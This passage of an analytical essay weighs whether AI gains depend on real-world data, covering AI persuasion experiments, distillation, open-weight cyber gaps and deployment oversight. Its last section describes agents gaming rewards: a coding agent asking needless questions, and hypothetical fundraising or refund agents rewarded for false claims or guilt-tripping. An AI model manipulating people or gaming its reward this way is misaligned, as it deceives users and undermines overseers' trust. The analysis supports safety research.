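Experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford suggest that persuasion does not need practice with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the political experiments, each participant rated a policy, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions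 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than those who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than that same comparison group.

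The researchers didn't train Claude to raise donations. They told it to explain what a donation would achieve, which earlier research had found to work. Anthropic may have trained Claude on some relevant conversations, but the researchers didn't need past fundraising chats labelled with how much each person gave.

In the debate experiments, AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. This also makes practice look less important, because an AI can write quickly without ever having practised on a person. AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

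More practice might still make the AI more persuasive. AISI won't release most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a persuasion model. The debaters saw such labels during eight hours of coaching, which showed them how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. Their results rose by one point, which could be chance. But each debater had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from, and a company with a popular chatbot could collect millions.

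These were also short chats between strangers, with little at stake. When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Winning someone's trust over a year is a much longer and messier task, and the experiments don't show whether an AI could do it without practice.

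### Running an organisation

There is very little evidence on whether an agent could run an organisation. The closest tests are Anthropic's office shop and Forsythe's simulated month, and in both the agent didn't face most of what makes leadership hard. Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, never had to keep a human staff loyal or survive a rival trying to put it out of business. An agent that can draft a good plan for a factory may still fail when managers refuse to carry it out.

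Reed's argument is most convincing for building up power through institutions, because most of the task is handling how customers, staff and competitors respond, and it can take years to learn whether a decision was right. A shortage of records of real work could therefore delay an AI trying to do this by itself. It would do less to stop a person who already ran an institution and used AI for hacking and persuasion.

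### Internal use and public release

Reed thinks the growing attention to internal deployment, meaning AI companies' use of their own models, may be misplaced. If he is right about where progress comes from, governments would learn more from watching the market than from watching data centres.

This seems right for most jobs but wrong for hacking and AI research, the two fields where agents can practise most easily without doing real-world work. Developers can improve these skills without new customers. For example, in AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the version that finished both ranges was a later version of a model AISI had already tested. AISI pointed out that big jumps don't always need a new release, so someone who watched only public launches could have missed the improvement.

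Safeguards also differ between internal and public deployment. AISI tested models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it says the results don't show how the models perform in public use. A company's own researchers may have access to a model in that less restricted state. For persuasion, regulators need to look at public use, because the effect depends on who is talking to the model and how often. Regulators should therefore watch public deployment more closely while keeping their current scrutiny of internal deployment.

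Another of Reed's predictions weakens the distinction. He suggests that AI companies may take over whole sectors one at a time, because the easiest way to get data from an industry is to own a business in it. If an AI company ran its own accountancy firm, its agents could learn from thousands of real clients without the company releasing a new model to anyone. The third column of answers in the table would then change from no to yes, field by field.

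### Whether data holders gain leverage

If real records are scarce and necessary, the people who hold them should be able to demand something in return. Reed argues that they have far more power than they realise. He says Ukraine already uses this power, and thinks Europe, with its long history of science and industry, could benefit as well.

A developer won't pay more for a company's records than it would cost to get the same improvement another way. Suppose an airline's records would be worth $300 million to an AI company, but $50 million of simulation would work equally well. The airline can then charge at most $50 million, and less if a rival airline is also selling. If a simulator needs only a few hundred real traces, as in the modest version of the claim, almost any company in the industry can supply them.

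Ukraine is in a much stronger bargaining position than Spirit Airlines was. Reed doubts that any AI company has data that could show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. The answer depends on an enemy who keeps adapting, so last year's records go out of date, and simulated records can't easily replace real ones. Spirit had creditors to pay and could offer only a large archive of fairly ordinary office work, with no future records.

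A data holder that can bargain over the price of its records can't necessarily prevent dangerous capabilities. It can attach conditions to a sale, as the airline's staff eventually did, but it may prefer the money. It also loses much of its bargaining power once it hands over a copy, unless the buyer will need fresh records later. In fields such as AI research, the developers hold the data themselves, so no outside data holder can veto progress.

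### Copying traces from a leading model

A developer that cannot get records of real work may be able to copy the skill of a rival that has them through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the rival's model. Transformer writes that smaller companies can in effect multiply their computing power severalfold by distilling larger models, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so illicitly.

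Agent traces are hard to keep secret. A developer can hide a model's private reasoning, but a coding agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer to do its work. The customer can see these and how the environment responds. If the leading model learned from a million real users to check an invoice number before paying, another developer can train on that model's traces and get the same habit without those users.

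As with Simia, the copy will probably stay less capable than the model that wrote the traces unless the copier has an RL environment too. The copier also gets few examples of situations in which nobody thought to test the leading model.

The best measure of how quickly cyber skills spread is the gap between the leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found a gap of about four months on short, narrow tasks and seven months on its ranges. In 2025, AISI's tests had shown gaps of six to ten months. The gap may be wider on the ranges because long attacks are harder to copy. AISI treats the range figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether the open models lack hacking skill or lose track of long plans.

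These gaps don't show how much of the catching up came from copying, because open developers also do their own research, buy environments and read the same papers. The gaps also don't guarantee that an open model will solve Zero Energy seven months after GPT-6 Astra did. AISI cautioned of its earlier comparison that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps. Even so, a developer whose advantage in hacking rests on expensive private data should expect to keep it for months rather than years. After that, people may be able to run a similar model with no safeguards.

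### When the reward is a person's reaction

Putting agents to work among real people would supply the missing data, but it would also give them practice at influencing people. Cursor's coding agent learned to ask needless questions because of a gap in its reward. Its users were programmers who could read the code, but other users will find it harder to tell when an agent is trying to increase its reward rather than help them.

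Suppose a charity trains a fundraising agent on donations. RL then reinforces everything the agent wrote to the people who gave, including anything false. Donors are unlikely to correct this. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

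The same problem affects the "grounded" rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend. If a shop rewards its refund agent when a customer comes back, for example, the agent could earn the reward by settling the refund fairly or by making the customer feel guilty about shopping elsewhere. The shop's sales figures would look the same for a while in both cases.

A developer can try to discourage dishonesty by penalizing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used software that picks out each factual claim and checks it against the web, and a similar tool could be used to lower the agent's reward for each false claim it finds. If one more false claim raises the average donation by 2p and the checker catches half of them, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 4p for lying to reduce the agent's average reward. But the agent could still mislead a donor by choosing which true facts to mention,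 and the checker would not detect this.
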